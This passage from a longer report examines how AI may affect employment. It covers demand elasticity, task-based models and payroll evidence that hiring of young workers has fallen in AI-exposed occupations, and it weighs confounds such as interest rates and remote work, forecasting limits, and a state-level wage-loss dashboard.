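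Over a longer period, a firm can change the jobs themselves. In the chain model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues, the firm weighs wages against the time spent handing work over. A broad job requires someone with many skills, who commands a higher wage, but dividing the work among several people adds handovers. AI reduces the skill needed for each task, which makes broad jobs cheaper to fill. It can also make handovers quicker, which favours narrow jobs. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will get broader or narrower. The same AI capability could let one firm merge three jobs into one and another divide a professional's work among lower-paid staff.

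### What happens when the product gets cheaper

A firm that needs fewer people per unit of output may not need fewer people overall. That depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, a 1 percent price cut increases the number of units sold by about 1.5 percent.

Suppose AI reduces the labour needed per unit by 30 percent and the price falls in proportion, to 0.7 of its old level. Sales become 0.7^(−e) times what they were. Each unit needs 0.7 times as much labour, so employment becomes

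0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1 − e)

times its old level. If e is 0.5, employment falls by 16 percent. If e is 1, employment doesn't change, and if e is 1.5, it rises by 20 percent. The same AI system, with the same benchmark score, could therefore have opposite effects in two industries.

The formula assumes that labour is the firm's only cost, AI is free, and competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving. It also assumes that wages, hours per worker and customers' incomes stay constant, and that e is the same at every price. If wages are 60 percent of costs, a 30 percent labour saving reduces the price by only 18 percent. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall at all.

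| Price elasticity | Price falls 30% | Price falls 18% | Price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −23% | −30% |
| 1 | 0% | −15% | −30% |
| 1.5 | +20% | −6% | −30% |

With the 18 percent price cut, employment falls unless e is about 1.8 or higher. The first column is therefore close to a best case for workers, at least among these three.

The formula also assumes that people do the same share of the work on additional units as on existing ones. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, even though the simple formula gives a 20 percent rise in employment. The likely reason is that AI competed for whole positions, including new ones. Displacement almost disappeared only when the elasticity was 4 or more. At 1.5, more people lost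 work through reduced hiring than through layoffs (13.0 versus 8.6), so a count of dismissals would have missed most of the loss.

Optimists often appeal to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had cited it as a reason AI might create work. He also cited Amdahl's law from computing, under which the slowest part limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90 percent of a job instantly, a worker who spends all day on the remaining 10 percent can finish at most ten times as much. The worker keeps a full day's work only if somebody wants that much output.

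### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo apply their task model to labour demand across the whole economy. They distinguish the displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks; the productivity effect, in which demand for people rises in the remaining tasks; and the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks for people arise.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, so total pay is 60. If automation lowers their share to 50 percent, output has to rise by more than 20 percent for total pay to grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that automation always reduces labour's share but can raise or lower demand for labour. In their framework, a machine that is barely cheaper than a worker is bad for labour because it takes over the task but adds little to output. Better AI would displace more work but could also raise output much more.

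New tasks restore some of labour's share. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and co-authors that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Someone counting only the tasks that machines could do in 1940 would have missed most of the later labour market.

But those new jobs appeared over 78 years, at an uneven rate. The same paper cites estimates by Jeffrey Lin that 8.2 percent of workers were in new kinds of work in 1990 and only 4.4 percent in 2000. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their 2019 paper to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. The balance between displacement and new tasks had therefore begun to shift against workers before language models arrived.

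New work may also go to people other than those who lost their jobs. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that new work pays more because it requires scarce expertise. A displaced clerk may not have that expertise.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Two occupations can lose the same number of tasks and fare differently. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), argue that the outcome depends largely on whether automation removes an occupation's expert tasks or its routine, less skilled ones. Removing the less skilled tasks leaves harder work that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises. Removing the expert tasks leaves work that more people can do, so employment grows and pay falls. In some jobs, though, a routine task is the most expert part.

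Their main example compares how computers changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost checks and price calculations that had required some training, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
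| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations when they compared task lists from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise from the wording of each task, treating rare, field-specific words as signs of specialised knowledge. They also found that occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. An exposure score can capture at most this effect of losing tasks, because it doesn't distinguish expert tasks from others.

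The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, as in the low-elasticity case above. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 but acknowledge this alternative. Weak demand alone would not easily explain the 39 percent rise in pay, unless the lowest-paid clerks were the ones who left.

The argument implies that employment can be a misleading measure of harm from AI. If models take over the hardest parts of legal or financial work, more people may be able to do the rest. The occupation could then grow while experienced workers lose much of the pay their training used to earn them. A forecast based only on the number of jobs would miss large wage losses, which are also a form of economic disruption.

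### Why AI might break the pattern

All the buffers described so far depend on people remaining better than machines at enough other work. Cash machines couldn't sell loans, and accounting software couldn't question a manager about a strange payment, so workers could concentrate on those tasks or move to an occupation the technology hadn't affected. If AI can do most tasks in most occupations at once, all these buffers weaken.

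Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work by itself for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January that it might be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. Such a system could check its own work and do the tasks before and after the one it first took over, which might leave the worker no task to concentrate on. In the O-ring model, a worker gains from automation only while such a task remains.

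Demand would also have to grow much more to keep employment steady. If labour per unit falls by 30 percent, customers must buy 43 percent more. If it falls by 90 percent, they must buy ten times as much. People might want ten times as much software or medical advice, but they are unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns or insurance claims. An elasticity estimated from small price changes is little help in predicting how demand would respond to changes this large.

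New tasks may not protect workers either. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's notation, new tasks help workers by raising *N*, the upper end of the range of tasks, above *I*, the limit of automation. Earlier machines had to be redesigned for each new task. A general AI system might learn a new computer-based task as quickly as a person could, and then *I* would rise along with *N*. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a race between displacement and new work, in which labour's share of income falls if displacement is faster. It assumes that further improvements in AI create new tasks at a diminishing rate.

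The worked example also held customers' incomes constant, which is reasonable for one industry but not if many industries cut staff together. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 16 percent drop in demand at every price would cancel the employment gain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this loss of demand. A firm that lays off workers keeps the savings, but all firms share the loss of those workers' spending. If every task is equally easy to automate, every firm replaces its entire workforce, even though they would all earn higher profits if they all automated less. The basic version keeps wages fixed and leaves out what owners do with their extra income. An extension that allows for both is more realistic, because profits spent or invested elsewhere could replace some of the lost demand.

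The argument from breadth is strong if its premise is true, but so far the premise is only partly true. Models can attempt tasks in nearly every office occupation, which no earlier machine could. But in July the best agent completed only about one in six freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, and much work is physical. While these gaps remain, some workers can still move into work that AI does badly, though the move will be slow or costly for many.

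The historical record doesn't prove the optimists right, because every case in it comes from a technology that left people with a great deal to do. Speed also matters. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that past adjustments could take a generation, and Amodei himself cautioned, in the exchange Fortune reported, that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. Even if new work eventually replaced every lost job, a clerk who lost her job at 50 might reach retirement before the new work arrived.

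## Have the measures predicted changes in employment since 2022?

The measures have only partly predicted changes in employment since 2022. In American payroll data, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen behind in the occupations that researchers rated as highly exposed in 2023. But experienced workers in the same occupations have so far been spared, which the ratings gave no reason to expect. Studies of total employment and unemployment find little effect from AI, and economists disagree about how much of the gap for young workers AI has caused.

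### What a fair test needs

Researchers should set a score before they see the outcome, or they may choose a measure that happens to fit job losses they already know about. The exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues nearly meet this condition, since they date from a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Usage data don't, because Anthropic published its first figures in 2025, and by then AI use in an occupation could partly reflect changes that employers had already made.

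*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring college majors. A major's score depends on which occupations its recent graduates usually enter and how exposed the tasks in those occupations are to AI. Because the score uses data from before AI was widely adopted, later adoption can't affect it.

A test also needs a comparison group, since employment in an exposed occupation may fall because the economy is slowing. Economists therefore compare the change in employment among exposed workers with the change among less exposed workers over the same period. This method, called difference in differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally.

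Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones doesn't remove influences that hit the exposed ones harder, and several arose around the time ChatGPT appeared. US interest rates began rising in March 2022. Many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Office staff had also begun working from home, which may have made employers less willing to hire beginners who need supervision. A convincing study has to separate the effects of AI from the effects of all these changes.

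### A growing gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five equal groups, mainly by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compares workers of the same age across the groups.

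Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 rather than 110, where November 2022 is 100).

The 2025 versions of the study reported declines of 13 percent and then 16 percent, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure that the researchers now prefer, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in about a year. Comparing the headline figures would overstate that growth as 6 points. The adjusted estimates still show a decline, but they have become more sensitive to the details of the method since the researchers improved their data processing.

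Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35–49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample. The gap among young workers is hard to see in the totals because workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and only about 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to roughly 1 percent of all employment in the data.

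The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it in the most exposed. Base pay hardly diverged, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no data on bonuses or shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

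The gap is smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, than in the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points and could have been due to chance. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at about 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

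Part of this disagreement may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024 and advises against comparing totals across years. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, and young people may have found work at smaller ones. The 19 percent figure therefore describes ADP's clients and shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

Government records of hiring give some support to the payroll findings. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in most sectors, more exposed industries had lower early-career employment and fewer hires. The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which fits the AI explanation but is suspiciously fast, since most firms needed time to adopt the technology. Tucker also finds some evidence that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

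### Unemployment, and evidence from other sources

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic looked at unemployment instead, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 percent who have none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and any small increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

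The survey is large enough to detect a relative increase in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The general unemployment rate roughly doubled in the recession of 2007–2009. A similar doubling among the most exposed workers, from 3 to 6 percent, would have been visible in the survey, but a rise of half a point might not have been.

They also measured how often people aged 22–25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which this age group enters highly exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level, relative to unexposed occupations. Workers over 25 show no such drop. The researchers describe the result as "just barely statistically significant". They also ran several other comparisons, and four independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. But the payroll data had already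 given them a reason to look for this drop, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

Hiring can slow in exposed occupations without unemployment rising in them. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so many graduates looking for their first job aren't assigned to an occupation. Others stay in a job they had hoped to leave, take different work or go back to university.

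The Budget Lab at Yale has used the same survey to track the mix of occupations in the economy. Its researchers reason that any important restructuring by AI would change that mix, and by October 2025 they had found nothing unusual, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence against a large upheaval up to that date. But the mix of occupations doesn't reflect changes within an occupation, such as a firm replacing two junior programmers with one senior and one mid-level programmer.

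In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI adoption to administrative records of people's work. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, as Lambert and Schindler (2026) report in *The Broken Ladder*. The study has the advantage of measuring whether people actually used AI, not whether they could have. However, it covers only the period before long-running AI agents became common, and data on earnings and hours reveal little about applicants whom firms didn't hire.

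Several studies from the autumn of 2026 also weaken the case that AI is shutting young people out of work. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, summarise three of them:

| Study | Coverage | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlie and Wu, September | Recent US college graduates | No significant relative increase in unemployment |
| Ando and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund, October | Online job adverts in 110 economies | Adverts fell relatively in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts |
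| Arntz and co-authors, October | German workers aged 20–29 | A negative but insignificant link between exposure and employment after accounting for remote work and the recession |

Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll study, because graduates who can't enter an exposed occupation may take another job. Ando and co-authors' result is harder to reconcile with it, because they find lower demand in exposed occupations but not the difference between junior and senior staff that appears in the American data.

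Canadian figures give clearer evidence against AI as the cause of falling youth hiring. A Statistics Canada study reported in HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* compares the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15–29, the hiring rate fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell by a larger share, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. But it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi suggests that firms had hired too many people.

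The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* that AI probably isn't the reason unemployment has risen among young Americans, because it has risen both for those with degrees and for those without, and graduates are more exposed to AI. This assumes that education is a good proxy for exposure, which payroll data give us reason to doubt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed.

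### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google economists had blamed the decline in young workers' employment on higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by accounting for how strongly each occupation usually responds to rates. They also tested remote work and education as explanations. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22–25, from November 2022 to June 2026. It covers firms present in the data since 2018.

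| Held constant across occupations | Difference, percentage points | Statistically significant at the 5 percent level? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | Yes |
| Whether the work can be done remotely | −17.3 | Yes |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | No |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | No |

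Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate. Construction, for example, depends heavily on rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how much the 2022 increases hurt software firms. In a February 2026 follow-up, the Stanford researchers gave more weight to interest rates and acknowledged that meaningful effects of AI might not have begun until 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

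The pandemic boom explains only part of the decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

Education is the most serious problem for the payroll study. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimate shrinks by about half. With all the controls included, the plausible range is −19 to +3 points. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for other reasons.

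But holding education constant may also remove part of AI's real effect. Models learn from text and are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so employment in jobs that require a degree may have suffered because of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without education as the two ends of a range. They can't say where in that range the true effect lies, and they probably can't work it out from their data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

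A general fall in hiring might also hurt young people in exposed jobs most, even if AI had no effect. These jobs are more likely to require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and the number of staff aged 22–25 falls quickly when employers stop recruiting. The researchers reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds, though the younger sample is small and its figures fluctuate more.

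### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler offer the most developed alternative. They argue that beginners cost more to supervise and learn more slowly when colleagues work from home. Firms hire beginners partly for the experienced workers they will become, so slower learning makes hiring them less attractive. They cite an estimate by Emanuel and co-authors that remote work accounts for 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

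Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The rank correlation across occupations is 0.77. A study that measures only AI exposure could therefore easily attribute an effect of remote work to AI.

To separate the effects of AI exposure and remote-work exposure, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, built from résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, each type of exposure predicts that in an occupation two standard deviations more exposed, the junior share of new hires falls by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the model includes both, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect becomes much smaller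 and is often indistinguishable from zero.

If the AI scores were less accurate than the remote-work scores, a model with both could wrongly attribute AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

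The timing supports them too. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that the junior share of new hires in all four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT launched, so AI chatbots can't have caused that earlier fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, which lowered their estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They conclude that the data must differ. They use employers' payroll records from ADP, while Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and adverts. They also define "junior" by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler mainly use the seniority of the position.

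The reply includes a more persuasive test, which looks at workers such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, who have fairly high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home. Employment of young workers in occupations like these has also fallen relative to that of young workers in less exposed occupations, which remote work can't easily explain.

Remote work and AI have probably both played a part, since remote work doesn't explain what happened to receptionists and AI doesn't explain why junior hiring fell before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025. The exposure scores picked the right occupations, but if they did so partly because they also identify jobs that people can do from home, they might stop working as predictors once employers have adapted to remote work.

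Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't has produced almost the opposite result. The payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms. At those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 percent in the two years after adoption, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Humlum takes this as evidence against the idea that AI is replacing beginners. But successful firms are more likely both to buy AI and to recruit, and a firm that grows with AI may take business from rivals, which then hire fewer people.

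### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counts job cuts announced by American employers and groups them by the reasons employers give, such as AI. These counts are quick and easy to understand, and newspapers often cite them. But they don't test any of the measures in this debate, because they record employers' explanations and don't compare the cuts with what would have happened without AI.

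The counts can be too high because a company that is losing customers, or that hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. A company may also cut fewer jobs than it announced, or later hire people for similar work.

Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, the managers expected it to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff, especially beginners. Managers at firms where revenue was falling and expected to keep falling were clearly more pessimistic than others, even compared with those at firms of the same size and industry. Struggling firms might be using AI to save money, but some of their managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

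The counts can also be too low because an employer who fears bad publicity can describe layoffs as restructuring. More importantly, layoff counts miss vacancies that a firm never advertises, and in the payroll data reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

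Surveys of workers have the same weakness. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent of the 1,250 Americans YouGov surveyed in the summer of 2026, fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About as many weren't sure, and about 9 percent thought AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance. Someone whose employer blamed a reorganisation may not know whether AI was involved, and a graduate who never got an interview has no lost job to report.

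Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the task-based approach. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. This supports the idea that employers consider the tasks and not just the person's seniority, although a choice on a questionnaire has no consequences for the manager.

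### Which measure tracks the changes best?

Theoretical exposure scores do well at identifying the broad group of occupations in which young workers have lost ground, and the choice of score makes little difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative scores, including Microsoft's applicability score. With each one, they found that employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. The results may agree only because all the scores separate office work from manual work.

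The scores were much worse at predicting which workers within an occupation would be affected. They rate tasks and contain no information about age. A government that relied on them in 2023 might have prepared retraining for mid-career office staff, whose employment has since grown, and overlooked people trying to get their first job.

The automation share, taken from Anthropic's usage data, is more informative. It is the share of an occupation's AI use in which people hand tasks over to the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the augmentation share and the overall amount of use in one model. The table shows how much employment growth changed, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on each measure.

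| Age group | Automation share | Augmentation share | Overall use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −2.0 |

For the youngest workers, only the automation figure is statistically significant. Its effect weakens with age, and among workers in their forties a higher augmentation share goes with faster growth. The automation result hardly changes with newer data that include business use through the API (−8.4 for ages 22–25), even though Anthropic has changed its methods. How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than how much they use it, which would make sense if employers need fewer staff mainly when AI can take over whole tasks.

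But the researchers used Anthropic data released in March 2025 to explain changes that began in November 2022. The automation share has therefore mostly explained changes that had already happened, and nobody could have used it for a forecast in 2023. The researchers also left theoretical exposure out of that model, so the result doesn't show which of the two is the better predictor.

There is less evidence on observed exposure. When compared with actual outcomes rather than official projections, it has shown no clear link with unemployment and a barely significant link with the rate at which young people find jobs.

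Real forecasts should soon be easier to check. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates the payroll results every month, so anyone can now choose an exposure score in advance and compare it with later results. The exposure scores have already passed a modest version of this test, since the gap first reported in August 2025 has continued to widen in the same occupations, but extending the existing trend would have predicted that too.

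Benchmark scores seem to have been tested even less. As background, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention GDPval and the coding benchmark SWE-bench, on which the best score rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. But neither they nor Anthropic use a benchmark score to predict employment. A model's overall score would be little help anyway, because it is the same for every occupation, and almost anything that rose steadily after 2022 would appear to track the growing gap.

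GDPval has rough results for each occupation, which researchers could compare with later hiring. But the payroll shortfall among young workers had already reached 15 percent in July 2025, before OpenAI published the benchmark. If AI caused much of that shortfall, GDPval came too late to warn of the first changes in employment.

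## What would turn these measures into a usable forecast?

A usable forecast of job losses must specify which occupations will shrink, by how much, by when and with what probability. A hypothetical example is a 30 percent chance that the United States will have at least 15 percent fewer customer service representatives in December 2028 than in December 2026. None of the measures described so far takes this form. Exposure scores suggest which occupations to watch, and the trend in benchmark scores gives a vague idea of timing, but neither provides the size or probability of job losses.

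The forecaster also has to choose what to compare the forecast with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects 13 percent fewer bank tellers by 2035, so a prediction that teller jobs will decline adds nothing unless it predicts a larger or earlier fall. A finance ministry planning its spending on unemployment benefits needs to know total job losses, whatever the cause, while someone deciding how to respond to AI needs to know the losses that AI adds.

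Probability forecasts are hard to check. If a forecaster gives each of 100 occupations a 30 percent chance of shrinking by a stated amount over the next two years, about 30 of them should shrink that much. But many occupations shrink together in a recession, so the 100 forecasts provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

Anthropic describes observed exposure as part of an early-warning system. In Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory say they want the measure in place before large effects appear, so that later findings will be more reliable than those of studies designed afterwards. The plan is to detect disruption soon after it starts, which is easier than predicting its size and date.

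### Why a ranking isn't enough

Suppose 10 of 100 occupations will lose many jobs over the next three years. A measure flags 8 of those 10 but also 27 of the other 90, so only 8 of the 35 occupations it flags will lose many jobs.

| | Will lose many jobs | Won't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 63 | 65 |

Only 8 of the 35 flags, or 23 percent, are right. False alarms outnumber correct flags because safe occupations outnumber endangered ones nine to one. If only 2 occupations in 100 were going to lose many jobs and the measure had the same error rates, about 5 percent of its flags would be right.

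The flags are still informative. A flagged occupation has a 23 percent chance of heavy losses, compared with 3 percent for an unflagged one and 10 percent for one picked at random. One way to measure the improvement is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if heavy losses occur and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave every occupation a 10 percent chance would score 0.090, and one who used the flags would score 0.081. The flags catch eight of the ten occupations that suffer heavy losses, but they improve the score by only about a tenth.

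### Acting early or waiting

An official can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off or waiting for more evidence. A higher cut-off misses more occupations at risk, and waiting leaves less time to prepare. The better choice depends on how much preparing costs and how much harm it prevents.

Suppose preparing an occupation costs $10 million and prevents $60 million of harm if the job losses come. Acting on all 35 flags costs $350 million and prevents $480 million of harm, a net gain of $130 million. If we wait a year, hiring data cut the false alarms from 27 to 7, but preparing late prevents only half as much harm. Acting on the 15 remaining flags then costs $150 million and prevents $240 million of harm, a net gain of $90 million. In this example, acting early is better even though 27 of the 35 flags are false alarms.

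If preparing costs $15 million per occupation, waiting becomes the better choice, because it gains $15 million while acting early loses $45 million. Weak early signals such as exposure scores can therefore justify cheap steps, like collecting better data, but an expensive programme needs stronger evidence. False alarms also do harm that this example leaves out. Students might avoid an occupation that turns out to need them, and officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore a correct one.

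Monthly data can produce false alarms too. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, put the gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −40 percent in July and −29 percent in its September edition. An official using −35 percent as the threshold for an alarm would have raised one in July and cancelled it two months later.

### The wage-loss dashboard

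In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched a public dashboard that shows AI-related job loss in dollars per person for each US state. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (CAIS, 2026) lists the dashboard's inputs as job cuts attributed to AI, the affected workers' average salary, and "potential wages lost". CAIS also cites the Remote Labor Index, which scores AI agents on paid freelance projects, as real data for the wider debate about automation. But it doesn't list the index score as an input, so a rise in the score from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, or a grading error, might not change the dollar figures.

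The simplest calculation that fits these inputs is

loss per resident = (job cuts attributed to AI × average salary) / population

CAIS cites Challenger, Gray and Christmas's count of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026 and uses a software engineer's salary of $90,000 as an example. At that salary, 100,000 cuts total $9 billion, or about $26 per resident of the country.

The loss estimate depends almost entirely on treating each announced cut as a full year's pay that AI has removed from the economy. If 40 percent of the cuts would have happened anyway, and the other workers found equally paid jobs after six months, the loss would be $2.7 billion, or about $8 per resident. CAIS acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and jobs that AI creates. The estimate could also be too low, since Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that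 displaced workers can earn less for more than a decade, and counts of announced cuts omit people firms would otherwise have hired.

The dashboard multiplies past job cuts by a salary, so it isn't a forecast, and extending the trend wouldn't produce a reliable one. The count for the first half of the year implies an annual total of more than 200,000. But AI accounted for only 3,462 announced cuts in August, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox*. At that pace, the annual total would be about 42,000. The gap may exist because employers announce many of their cuts early in the year, or because a few large companies dominate the total.

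Other researchers have converted estimates of what AI can do into dollar figures. *MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics Launches AI Labor Exposure Map* (Berry, 2026) reports that current AI could do work worth about $1.4 trillion a year in US wages. The figure assumes that every employer adopts AI and uses it to replace labour, so it is closer to an upper limit for today's technology than to a forecast.

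Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Tufts University, comes closer to a usable forecast because it gives a range. It estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The corresponding loss of income would be $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, or 2 to 15 percent of all US wages and salaries.

To estimate job losses from automation, the Tufts researchers assume that each percentage point of automation reduces employment by 0.75 points. If the true ratio were 0.25, and the estimate changed in proportion, their central estimate of jobs lost would fall to 3.1 million. In an industry where lower prices attract enough new customers, the ratio could even be negative, meaning automation would add jobs. Turning a Remote Labor Index score into lost wages would require a similar ratio, and nobody has measured it well.

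### What other data could add

The best source for that number would be a survey that asked the same firms, several times a year, which tasks they had given to AI and which vacancies they had left unfilled as a result. Researchers could then link the answers to payroll records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with workers' answers in Denmark, and estimate how each increase in AI use had affected the number of jobs. Managers may not know the answers or may not want to give them, but payroll records would at least show what happened to their staff.

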